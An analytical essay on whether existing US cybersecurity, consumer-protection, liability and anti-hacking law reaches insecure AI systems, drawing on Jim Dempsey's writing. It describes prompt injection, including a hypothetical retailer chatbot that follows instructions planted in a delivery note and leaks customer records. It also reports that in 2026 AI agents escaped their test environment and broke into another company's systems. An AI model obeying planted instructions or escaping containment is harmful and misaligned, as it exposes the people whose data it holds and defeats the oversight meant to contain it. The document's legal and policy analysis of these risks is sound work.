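# Jim Dempsey on whether existing cybersecurity law covers AI systems

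## Dempsey's claim that AI security is part of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity law requires organisations to protect computers and data against intruders. The United States has no single cybersecurity statute. Congress, federal agencies and the states have each written requirements for particular things, such as health records, financial data, critical infrastructure and software that the government buys, mostly without artificial intelligence in mind. An AI system is software, which suggests that the same rules apply to it, but an attacker can also make it fail by exploiting what it learned from its data, even if the code contains no mistakes. Whether existing law covers an insecure AI system depends first on whether such a weakness is a cybersecurity problem.

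Jim Dempsey thinks AI security is part of cybersecurity. He teaches cybersecurity law at UC Berkeley, advises a Stanford programme on geopolitics and technology, and writes often for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. In *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, published on April 11, 2023, Dempsey (2023) argued that organisations should start from that assumption and apply vulnerability management to their AI features, which means routinely finding, reporting, ranking and fixing or mitigating security weaknesses. He also argued that regulators should explain how the cybersecurity rules they already enforce apply to AI, just as the Federal Trade Commission and others had explained how anti-discrimination law applies to AI bias. He did not propose a separate AI security statute, because it was unclear what one would look like or how it would differ from cybersecurity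 law in general.

Dempsey starts by assuming that AI security is part of cybersecurity, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think something else is needed. He accepts that AI weaknesses differ from ordinary bugs, and even that some may resemble algorithmic bias more than software flaws.

### How attackers exploit AI systems

Dempsey's article accompanied a longer report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote with sixteen others. The report takes its definition of a vulnerability from ordinary security practice: a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An AI vulnerability is a weakness of that kind in an AI system, either in the model itself or in its connection to other components. The definition covers AI largely because it does not require a bug.

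In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the model misclassifies. Researchers got malicious files past an AI-based antivirus product by appending strings of text from a popular video game, which the product had learned to score as harmless. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it, began sending racist tweets within hours of its launch. An attacker can steal a model using only ordinary queries, by collecting its answers and using them to build a copy. Someone who copied Proofpoint's email spam filter this way could use the copy to work out which messages would get through.

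Prompt injection became prominent later, with language models. An attacker places instructions where a model will read them, to get the model to follow them. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for the recipient's email assistant to forward private messages to a stranger.

### The 2021 argument and its dilemma

Dempsey and Andrew Grotto, a colleague at Stanford, had made the case at length in November 2021 in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. They reasoned that AI models are software, that these models usually run alongside other software, and that for an attacker the AI is one more way into an organisation. They worried most about ignorance, and cited a Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems and to detect and respond to attacks on them.

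Cybersecurity already had a routine for dealing with weaknesses that nobody can eliminate entirely. An outside researcher finds a flaw and reports it through a channel the developer has published, often under a promise that researchers who follow the rules will face no legal action. The developer verifies the report and ranks it against others, then either remediates the flaw by removing it or mitigates it by making an attack less likely or less harmful. The researcher normally doesn't disclose the flaw until the developer has had a reasonable chance to fix it. Public flaws can receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Dempsey and Grotto wanted this routine to also cover training data, algorithms and models, and they counted a decision not to deploy a system as a form of mitigation.

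Some technical groundwork for the idea already existed. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) ran a thought experiment in which machine learning flaws received CVE numbers, and followed such a flaw from discovery to response. They found that academic researchers knew the flaws well but had no clear line of communication to the people who run security operations.

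A week after the working paper, Dempsey (2021) argued in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* that existing cybersecurity policies should already cover AI and that putting AI in a separate category would be a mistake. But he also argued that people had treated AI as outside existing legal frameworks for so long that many would not realise a rule covered it unless the rule mentioned it. He therefore proposed presuming that AI is covered and, for the time being, amending or interpreting the rules to say so. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had ordered federal agencies in 2020 to publish vulnerability disclosure policies, could state that the order extends to AI systems.

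Naming AI in the rules is sensible, but it carries a risk that Dempsey does not discuss. Once some rules name AI, a company's lawyer can argue that the others were never meant to cover it. The change works only if regulators present each mention of AI as a clarification of what the rule already meant.

Later research supports the worry about awareness. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI-related risks. If companies that sell AI leave it out of their own security policies, a hospital or bank that only buys it may well do the same.

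### What the workshop can and cannot show

The 2021 paper took the phrase "the threat is not hypothetical" from a national commission on AI and gave three examples from outside the laboratory: Tay, the antivirus trick, and a closed-road test in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent remotely compromised a Tesla's autopilot. The last two involved commercial products, but the attackers in both cases were researchers.

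In July 2022, Dempsey helped organise a workshop held by Stanford and Georgetown. It brought together security staff and professional attackers of AI systems from industry, academics who study such attacks, lawyers, and officials responsible for overseeing AI. Participants included people from Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta. Dempsey asked them directly whether AI systems in real use were open to malicious compromise or whether the concern was only theoretical. The participants from industry and government all agreed that the problem was real. Some added that attackers did not yet favour AI as a way in because digital systems have so many other vulnerabilities. All expected attacks on AI to become more frequent.

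That is useful testimony from people who build and use these systems, but the group was chosen for its interest in the subject, and Dempsey reports its agreement without the incidents behind it. There was very little public evidence at the time. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues could find only one entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database that concerned a machine learning model, the Proofpoint spam filter. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, had collected 15 case studies of attacks on AI, and only the Tay case appeared to be a real-world attack of a type that researchers had studied.

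The small count is an unreliable measure of attacks, and the true number was probably higher. Many security teams lacked the expertise to recognise attacks on a model, and companies had reasons not to look for them, since news of an AI flaw attracts attention. Still, the small count explains why the participants were unwilling to propose sweeping legal change.

A majority of participants endorsed the report's recommendations, but its seventeen authors state that individual signatories do not necessarily support each one. Dempsey's article is therefore better evidence of his own view than the report is.

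### Four differences, and the case for a separate process

Musser and colleagues did not pretend that AI flaws are ordinary bugs. They describe four differences:

1. An AI vulnerability generally arises from the interaction of training data and training algorithm. Developers often cannot predict it before they have trained the model, and they cannot easily test the full range of inputs that users might supply.
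2. A patch may require retraining the model, which can be expensive and can make it worse at its normal work. For some flaws there may be no feasible patch.
3. The flaw may be short-lived or local. Where a company keeps updating its model with new data, or runs differently tuned copies on many devices, neither an attack nor a defence may carry over from one version to another.
4. It is often uncertain what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses makes life harder for a facial recognition system, and few people would call that an attack.

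The second difference weakens the analogy with ordinary software the most. As an example of how quickly a repair can fail, Dempsey and Grotto cite defensive distillation, a technique that one group of researchers proposed to harden neural networks. Another group soon produced three attacks that defeated it every time.

The workshop participants nevertheless saw no need for a separate process. They thought the existing tools, including CVE numbers and the standard method of scoring severity, were broad enough for many types of AI vulnerability. This is partly because system administrators already leave known flaws in place when patching is difficult, and rely on mitigation. Many weaknesses also lie in the connection between a model and the rest of a product, where familiar measures such as input filtering may help.

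The participants did not agree, however, on how disclosure should work when there is no patch. One thought unfixable flaws should be kept more secret, because publishing them would help attackers. Another thought they should be kept less secret, because users need to know about them to protect themselves and there is no patch to wait for. The group left the question open, which is a sizeable gap because the period of silence before a fix is central to coordinated disclosure.

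Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had reached similar conclusions in an earlier study of disclosure. CSET expected fixes to be slower and less complete, and responsibility to shift from vendors to users, who would have to decide whether a system was safe enough to keep running. It also noted that attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and had so far been less disruptive in practice than in the laboratory.

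Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Position: Mind the Gap*. In a version revised in 2025, they call the attempt to adapt existing reporting processes "doomed to fail". Their best argument is that the general weaknesses are already known. Virtually every model is open to some form of attack, so cataloguing one more model as vulnerable to evasion is of little use. Defenders need to know which weaknesses attackers are exploiting, and how. Companies also keep their models and data confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce a reported attack. A single weakness can produce a new incident with every query, far more than a process built around engineers, lawyers and press officers could handle. The same error can also be dangerous in one product and trivial in another. For example, confusing red with green matters far more in a car's vision system than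 in one at a supermarket checkout.

These are good objections to the forms and timetables of vulnerability reporting, but they weaken Dempsey's claim less than the phrase "doomed to fail" suggests. Several of Bieringer and colleagues' proposed remedies, such as fuller reports and the release of harmful inputs in batches, look like the extensions that the workshop asked people to try. Their call for an independent body to oversee AI security reporting is a bigger departure, as is the adjudication panel in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, which proposes a dedicated disclosure system that would also cover flaws unrelated to security. Both could still operate alongside a company's ordinary security programme. Treating AI as part of cybersecurity settles which department of a company is responsible and which rules a regulator should consult. It does not provide a remedy for a flaw that nobody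 can remove, and a legal duty to fix known vulnerabilities would have to mean something different for a model than for a web server.

The existing system also has problems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system, arguing that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management.

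Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, supports the subset view with a different argument. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a May 2020 essay that he later reposted on Schneier on Security, he argues that most attackers will not bother with the machine learning. Researchers have put stickers on a stop sign to make a vision system read it as a speed limit, but an intruder who breaks into the computer can just swap the two labels. It is also easier to steal a model by hacking the machine that stores it than by sending it thousands of careful queries. Bieringer and colleagues concede that ordinary cybersecurity incidents remain more common. A recent case also fits this view. CISA added seven entries to its regular catalogue of exploited flaws in September 2026, including at least one in LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to language models, according to eSecurity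 Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

If Schneier is right, much of AI security is ordinary cybersecurity and should raise few new legal questions. Prompt injection fits this view less well. Programmers have long known about attacks in which a program treats data as commands, and they have standard ways to keep the two apart. Musser and colleagues note that those methods do not generally seem to work for AI vulnerabilities. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, so an attacker can simply put commands in text the model will read, without breaking into the system. Schneier acknowledged that attacks on the model are safer for the attacker than hacking a network and might scale better. His essay predates the products in which language models read text from strangers and then act on it.

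### The AI clause in the 2025 executive orders

The federal government has treated AI security as part of cybersecurity in at least one order. President Biden's Executive Order 14144, published in the Federal Register (2025) in January, gave three officials (the secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the director of national intelligence) 150 days to bring "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing processes for managing vulnerabilities. This included tracking and reporting incidents and sharing technical signs that an AI system has been compromised.

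President Trump amended the order on June 6, nine days before that deadline. His *Executive Order 14306* (2025) kept almost word for word the clause requiring agencies to manage AI flaws, but moved the date to November 1, 2025. It dropped a neighbouring provision directing four agencies to prioritise research on topics including how to design secure AI systems and how to recover from incidents involving them.

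Dempsey (2025), in *The Cybersecurity Patchwork Quilt Remains Incomplete*, lists the clause among the Biden measures that Trump preserved and says that he and Grotto recommended it in 2021. The clause closely matches their recommendation, including the reliance on existing processes, although neither order credits them. It is also narrow, because it places no duty on private companies and a general exception excludes national security systems. That exception matters because two of the three officials the clause names run the military and the intelligence agencies.

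It is unclear whether the agencies have carried out the instruction. The LiteLLM listing shows CISA handling flaws in AI tools through its ordinary catalogue, but those are conventional software flaws, which CISA could have listed without any new instruction. Gold Eagle, a federal programme announced in 2026, appears to be a separate effort that uses AI to help coordinate software repairs in general. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold the programme, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first. Dempsey does not seem to have returned to the clause in Lawfare. In May 2026, his July 2025 article was the latest Lawfare piece on the list of his work at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, though the list's newest entry of any kind was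 from August 2025.

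## Whether consumer protection, liability and hacking law reach an insecure AI system

The United States has no comprehensive AI statute, so whether the law covers an insecure AI system depends on older laws. Musser and colleagues list many that bear on AI, from contract and product liability to the disclosure rules for listed companies. They conclude that existing law covers AI "uneasily" and that courts and regulators have not yet clarified how far. Three bodies of law apply across almost all industries. Consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, and liability law, under which injured people can sue, can both be used against a company whose AI system was insecure. The third, the federal anti-hacking statute, applies mostly to the attacker.

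### What makes weak security unfair

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It says nothing about computers, but since 2005 the FTC has used it against companies that failed to protect consumer data with reasonable security. Congress has limited the word "unfair". Under section 5(n) of the act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC can call a practice unfair only if all of the following hold:

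1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

An AI product that leaks personal data can easily meet the first two conditions, since customers lose money or privacy and cannot inspect the model. The third is harder to meet. Changing a default password costs almost nothing, so a company that keeps one gains no benefit that could outweigh the harm. But a weakness in a model may be expensive or impossible to remove, and the company can then argue that the product's benefits outweigh a risk that no competitor has eliminated either.

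Musser and colleagues thought the FTC would have a stronger case where a weakness is common to all machine learning models, because companies can reasonably anticipate it. But that also helps the defence, since a weakness shared by all models often has no known fix. The FTC would do better to challenge the company's decisions about how it used the model: what data the model could reach, what actions it could take without approval, and whether it should have been used for that job at all.

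This part of the FTC's authority under the act also excludes banks, federal credit unions, airlines and some other carriers, so banking regulators are responsible for a bank's chatbot.

### Why the FTC's authority over security is contested

The FTC's best precedent is the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). According to the FTC, hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took payment card data from more than 619,000 consumers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text, and that one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had not given fair notice of what it required. The court rejected both arguments. But it was ruling on a motion to dismiss,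 so it took the FTC's allegations as true and never decided whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable.

Three years later the FTC lost *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) in the Eleventh Circuit. A file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had exposed the personal information of 9,300 people. A security firm downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, arranged for the FTC to get a copy. The FTC's in-house judge dismissed the case because he saw no substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD to create a "reasonably designed" security programme.

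The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that negligent security can be an unfair practice, but it threw out the FTC's order against LabMD for being too vague. The order required reasonable security without specifying what LabMD had to stop doing, and LabMD could have faced penalties of up to $41,484 for each day it disobeyed. A narrower order, such as one to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs, might have survived.

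Woodrow Hartzog (2018), a law professor, and a co-author called the opinion narrow and "far from crippling". That seems right for ordinary security, where the FTC can ask for encryption or firewalls, but the opinion is a bigger problem for AI. An order to make a model resist prompt injection would have the same defect as the LabMD order, because nobody can say exactly what compliance would involve. But an order to stop giving a chatbot access to records it does not need would be specific enough.

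Another doubt comes from *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 decision in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes rules on certain questions of great economic importance. Musser and colleagues warn that the same reasoning might apply to enforcement without rules, which is how the FTC has handled security.

Settlements limit the FTC's influence too. Most of its security cases end in them, and a company that violates section 5 of the FTC Act for the first time generally pays no civil penalty. The FTC can seek penalties from a company that violates a rule or a final order. It can also seek them from other companies that knowingly copy a practice it has condemned, but only if the earlier order was not a settlement. A settlement with one AI company would therefore put other companies on notice without exposing them to civil penalties.

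### Deception, and the AI cases so far

A deception case avoids much of this dispute. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to weigh injury against benefits, and it can bring a case even if no one has broken into the system.

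In 2023 Musser and colleagues knew of no case in which the FTC had directly treated the deployment of a vulnerable AI system as a violation. They expected that companies might face deception charges if they advertised models as robust despite foreseeable weaknesses. In December 2024 the FTC announced a similar complaint against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The company had claimed that its anti-spoofing technology ensured that a photo or video could not trick the system. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for this claim and for its claims of accuracy and freedom from bias.

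Holding a photograph up to a face scanner is a simple evasion attack, so the complaint concerned an AI vulnerability. But the alleged wrong was the unsupported advertising. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its product. The Record reported that the company would also have to test its system before making such claims again. Those terms don't require the software to withstand spoofing, and a competitor with the same weakness that made no such claims would not have faced the same charge.

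In the Rite Aid case of December 2023, the FTC brought an unfairness claim against a company that had deployed an AI system, for failures the company should have foreseen. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters and that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. The case ended with a ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. Nobody had attacked the system, but the same reasoning could easily extend to foreseeable attacks.

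The 2023 statement therefore needs a qualification. The FTC has since challenged a false promise of resistance to attack and, separately, a careless deployment, but it does not appear to have treated deploying a vulnerable AI system as unfair in itself.

The FTC's willingness to do so has shifted with its leadership. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an October 2026 column for the privacy association IAPP, traces the views of Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool. By the end of 2025 the FTC under Ferguson had vacated the order.

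In the summer of 2026, AI agents that had escaped their test environment broke into another company's systems. In September, Ferguson said that existing law was enough for now and that companies could not blame the agent, because the tool is not the problem "[i]f someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it". An FTC spokesperson soon confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The FTC subpoenaed marketing materials as well as internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic as AI Safety Incidents Trigger Consumer Protection* (2026). The demand for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is also considering deception.

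Ferguson's positions are more consistent than they look. He opposes action before anyone has shown harm, and the 2026 break-ins caused harm. The FTC is therefore more likely to act on a weakness that someone has exploited than on one that researchers have only demonstrated. Dempsey wanted regulators to explain in advance what they expect, and an investigation after the fact is a poor substitute. Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" already creates a de facto federal standard for detailed logs of what agents do, but one remark at a conference is weak support for that claim.

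### Why private lawsuits rarely produce a ruling

People harmed by weak security can sue, but Musser and colleagues say almost no cases end in a clear ruling on liability, and they name four obstacles.

A plaintiff suing for negligence must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. Courts hesitate to hold one party liable for a stranger's crime, and states differ on whether holding someone's data creates a duty to protect it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found such a duty in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), where hospital employees sued their employer over a data breach. The developer of an AI model is further removed from the people whose data leaked, since it may never have dealt with them or known that the data was there.

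In many states, the economic loss rule bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, those without physical injury or property damage, on the theory that people should allocate such losses by contract. This matters because most of the harm from a data leak is financial. The Pennsylvania court allowed the employees' claim despite the rule, but other courts apply it more strictly.

Contracts often don't help either, because software sellers routinely disclaim warranties and cap damages at roughly what the customer paid. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has probably accepted such terms, and its own customers have no contract with the model's developer.

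Finally, a claimant in federal court must show a concrete injury to have standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that people whose reports had not been sent to anyone could not claim damages for the risk that the reports might be sent later. In a data leak, an attacker receives the information, which helps claimants show injury, but courts disagree about whether people who have not yet suffered fraud have standing.

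Claims that get past these obstacles tend to settle, so judges seldom say what reasonable security would have required. In LabMD, the Eleventh Circuit held that a standard of unfairness must come from established law, and identified negligence law as the source of the standard in that case. This weakens the FTC's position too, because it is relying on a body of law with very few rulings on security.

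Recent suits against AI companies would help only some victims of insecure AI systems. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed after a teenager's death. These cases may establish that a chatbot is a product, or that its developer owes users a duty of care. But they concern physical harm, to which the economic loss rule does not apply, and a state does not have to show the kind of personal injury that a private claimant does. They would most help someone hurt when an attacker manipulates a car or a medical device. A customer whose address leaked would still face both obstacles.

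### Attacks on models, and attacks by agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal anti-hacking law. It does not require anyone to secure a system, and its section on civil suits expressly bars claims over the negligent design of software.

Many offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depend on access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the person's authorisation allows. Attacks on models often involve neither. Someone who copies a model by querying it uses an account the developer provided. A spammer who words a message to fool a filter has only sent an email, and a person who poisons training data may simply post it on a public website. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this part of the law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. A customer who copies a model in breach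 of the terms of service therefore probably does not break it either.

Another section, which forbids causing damage to a computer without authorisation, may fit better. It defines damage broadly enough to include corrupting data or software, or making either unavailable, so it could cover poisoned data or an input that makes a model stop working. It suits theft less well, because a model still works after someone copies it.

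Musser and colleagues nevertheless advised against amending the law. A ban on "AI hacking" is hard to write without also covering harmless behaviour, and critics had long complained that the CFAA was too broad. Security researchers had particular reason to worry. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith research, but a later administration could withdraw that policy. They also argued that other laws would usually cover a malicious attack. If someone put tape on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car and people were hurt, prosecutors could charge endangerment, and wire fraud law would cover many attacks that cost the victim money.

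The 2026 break-ins raise a different problem because the AI itself gained unauthorised access, perhaps without any person intending it. The CFAA requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to AI agents.

This undermines the assumption that other criminal laws would fill the gaps, since wire fraud also requires intent. It does not refute the 2023 advice, which concerned people who attack AI systems. Prosecutors can still pursue an attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection, but if the agent breaks in without such prompting, the remaining options are mainly negligence law and the FTC, with the difficulties already described. The objection about breadth is also weaker here, because Congress could make developers liable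 for break-ins by agents they failed to contain without making it a crime to trick a chatbot.

### A retailer's chatbot leaks 40,000 records

An invented example, with invented figures, shows how these laws fit together. An online clothing retailer runs a customer service chatbot on a model licensed from a developer. The retailer has connected the chatbot to its whole customer database, although the chatbot only needs the records of the customer it is talking to. An attacker places an order and writes instructions for the chatbot in the delivery note. When the chatbot reads the note, it sends the attacker the names, addresses and purchase histories of 40,000 customers. Scammers then pose as the retailer, and 500 customers lose an average of $300 each, or $150,000 in total.

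The retailer had promised on its website that it strictly controlled access to customer data. The developer had said on its sales page that its model blocked prompt injection, but it had no tests to support this. The licence disclaims warranties and caps damages at one year's fees, or $60,000.

Now suppose that the same attack only gets the chatbot to issue discount codes. The retailer loses $200,000 and no personal data leaks.

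| Claim | 40,000 records leak | Only discount codes leak |
|---|---|---|
| FTC against retailer, unfairness | Strong | Weak |
| FTC against developer, unfairness | Uncertain | Very weak |
| FTC against retailer, deception | Strong | Possible |
| FTC against developer, deception | Strong | Strong |
| Customers against retailer, negligence | Possible, depending on the state | None |
| Customers against developer, negligence | Weak | None |
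| Retailer against developer, contract | At most $60,000, perhaps nothing | At most $60,000, perhaps nothing |
| CFAA case against attacker | Arguable | Doubtful |

The FTC has an unfairness case against the retailer even if no one can cure prompt injection, because customers lost money in a way they could not have avoided and the retailer could cheaply have limited the chatbot to one customer's records at a time. An order requiring that limit would also be specific enough to satisfy the Eleventh Circuit. If only discount codes leak, the retailer bears the loss and no consumer is harmed. The FTC could still argue that the open database was "likely to cause" injury, since the next attacker might ask for something else, but Ferguson's FTC has shown little interest in harm that has not happened.

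The developer is harder to hold liable. It would argue that the retailer's database connection caused the leak and that no model can reliably block such instructions, but the second argument would contradict its own advertising. As in the IntelliVision case, the FTC would need only to show that the developer lacked evidence for a claim that mattered to buyers, so it could bring this charge even if no data leaked. Without a leak, the FTC could also still challenge the retailer's promise about customer data, because the chatbot had access to everything, but it would have less reason to do so.

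The 500 customers who lost money have standing to sue, but whether the other 39,500 do depends on the court. In a state that applies the economic loss rule strictly, even the 500 may recover nothing in negligence. A negligence claim against the developer would also require them to show that it owed them a duty of care.

Prosecutors could argue under the CFAA that the attacker obtained records he had no right to access. His lawyer would answer that the retailer had made them accessible to a chatbot that took instructions from anyone. Wire fraud is the more natural charge for the discount codes.

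## Which sector rules cover AI systems and where new duties are needed

The retailer with the leaking chatbot has no sector-specific security regulator, so the law applies to it mainly after customers have lost something. A bank, a hospital or a pipeline company with the same chatbot would also have to follow a sector rule, which is a security requirement that covers one industry and applies before anything goes wrong. Dempsey calls these rules a patchwork quilt. Congress and the agencies added them one industry at a time, and some vital industries still have none.

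### Rules that cover AI without naming it

*Stitching Together the Cybersecurity Patchwork Quilt* (Dempsey, 2024), a two-part Lawfare series, covers cybersecurity rules for data and infrastructure. It mentions AI only briefly, in discussing a proposed rule that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That rule concerns the misuse of AI, and the series doesn't discuss attacks on AI systems. But the rules it describes cover many AI systems because they apply to the data a system contains or the infrastructure it belongs to.

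The data rules apply to records even when they are used to build an AI model. In February 2024, President Biden directed the Justice Department to restrict transfers of Americans' bulk health, financial, genetic and location data to China, Russia and four other countries. The resulting rule took effect in April 2025. A company that gives a Chinese contractor a large set of patient records to train a diagnostic model is therefore transferring health data.

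The infrastructure rules apply to equipment. After a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued binding directives for pipelines, and later for railroads and aviation. The Coast Guard proposed rules for ports and vessels in February 2024 and finalized them in January 2025. As Dempsey describes the proposal, owners must look for vulnerabilities across all their networks, write a security plan for the Coast Guard to approve, and take specific measures such as locking accounts after repeated failed logins. If a port uses an AI model to schedule its cranes, the model runs on those networks, so the port must include it in the search for vulnerabilities.

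A few words in a statute can be enough to provide such coverage. Congress added "including cybersecurity protection" to the legal definition of a reliability standard for electric power, and a set of mandatory security standards for the grid is based on that phrase.

However, a rule that covers an AI system may not protect it. Suppose a pipeline company uses a model to detect leaks from pressure readings, and an attacker feeds it false readings for months until it learns to treat the signs of a leak as normal. The company's duty to assess its risks covers this attack, but stronger passwords and separated networks may not stop it, and an assessor who has never heard of data poisoning will not look for it. This is the best reason for regulators to explain how their rules apply to AI, as Dempsey asks them to do.

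### Industries with no binding rule

Drinking water is Dempsey's main example of a gap. Hackers working for Iran, China and Russia have all compromised American water systems. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the states that their existing inspections of water systems must cover cybersecurity. Water companies' trade associations and Republican state attorneys general challenged this in court, and the EPA abandoned the effort. A year later the White House wrote to governors asking that water systems change their default passwords.

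A federal statute requires water systems to assess their risks and plan for emergencies, but Dempsey points out that it gives nobody the power to make them fix the problems they find. A utility that uses a model to set chlorine doses could record in its assessment that tampering with a sensor would make the model set the wrong dose, and lawfully leave the problem unfixed.

Dempsey proposes several short amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act. One would let the EPA issue a national cybersecurity regulation, perhaps only for water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Another would require states to adopt adequate standards to keep their role as enforcers. The water industry prefers to write its own rules subject to EPA approval, much as the power industry does, and Dempsey thinks that would be better than nothing. None of these proposals would need to mention AI.

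In July 2025 Dempsey still counted drinking water as a major gap, along with health care, telecommunications and emergency services. The word "gap" means something different in each:

- **Health care** has binding rules for data. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to analyse risks to electronic patient records, which includes an AI tool that reads them. What failed was a plan to make hospitals meet wider security requirements as a condition of Medicare and Medicaid payments. The health department proposed an overhaul of the HIPAA rule around the start of 2025, and explained in the proposal that AI tools handling patient data belong in the risk analysis.
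- **Telecommunications** briefly had a rule. After Chinese hackers had penetrated American phone networks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that a 1994 wiretapping law obliges carriers to secure them. It rescinded the ruling that November. Dempsey had already called the same law a poor basis for regulating internet routing.
- **Emergency services** appear on the list without any account of what the government tried.

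The water and telecommunications efforts both relied on old statutes that do not clearly mention cybersecurity. That became riskier in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The decision also limits what Dempsey's 2023 request can achieve. An agency can explain that a valid security rule covers AI, but doing so would not give the EPA a power that Congress never granted.

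### How regulators answered Dempsey's request

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), one of the regulators Dempsey named in his 2023 request, addressed the issue on October 16, 2024, in a letter to the banks, insurers and other companies it regulates. These companies must already follow its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500. According to Inside Privacy's *NYDFS Issues Industry Guidance on Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence*, the letter adds no requirements, but DFS takes the position that Part 500 already requires companies to assess and manage AI risks. Their yearly risk assessments must consider AI, and their incident response plans should cover incidents that involve it. DFS also recommends contract terms for vendors that use AI and an immediate inventory of the data that AI systems hold.

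The letter meets the request only in part. Two of the four main risks it lists concern criminals who use AI, for example to fake an executive's voice. The other two, large stores of private data and dependence on vendors, concern a company's own use of AI. None of the four covers poisoned training data or inputs crafted to fool a model. The advice that comes closest to addressing an AI vulnerability is to watch for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information.

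DFS returned to the subject on May 21, 2026, with two letters, one about frontier models (the most capable AI models) and one about periods of heightened threat. Neither creates new legal requirements, as Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) notes. But DFS instructs companies to judge whether their Part 500 programmes are still adequate, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance*. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the letters encourage measures beyond the regulation's minimum. The letters are mostly about attackers who use AI to find flaws faster.

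Non-binding letters can change what a binding rule requires in practice. Part 500 requires companies to update their risk assessments when a change in technology materially alters their risk. In September 2026, DFS described the launch of powerful new models as a development that can require such an update, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A bank that skipped a required update would violate Part 500 itself, and the letter would make it hard for the bank to claim it had no warning.

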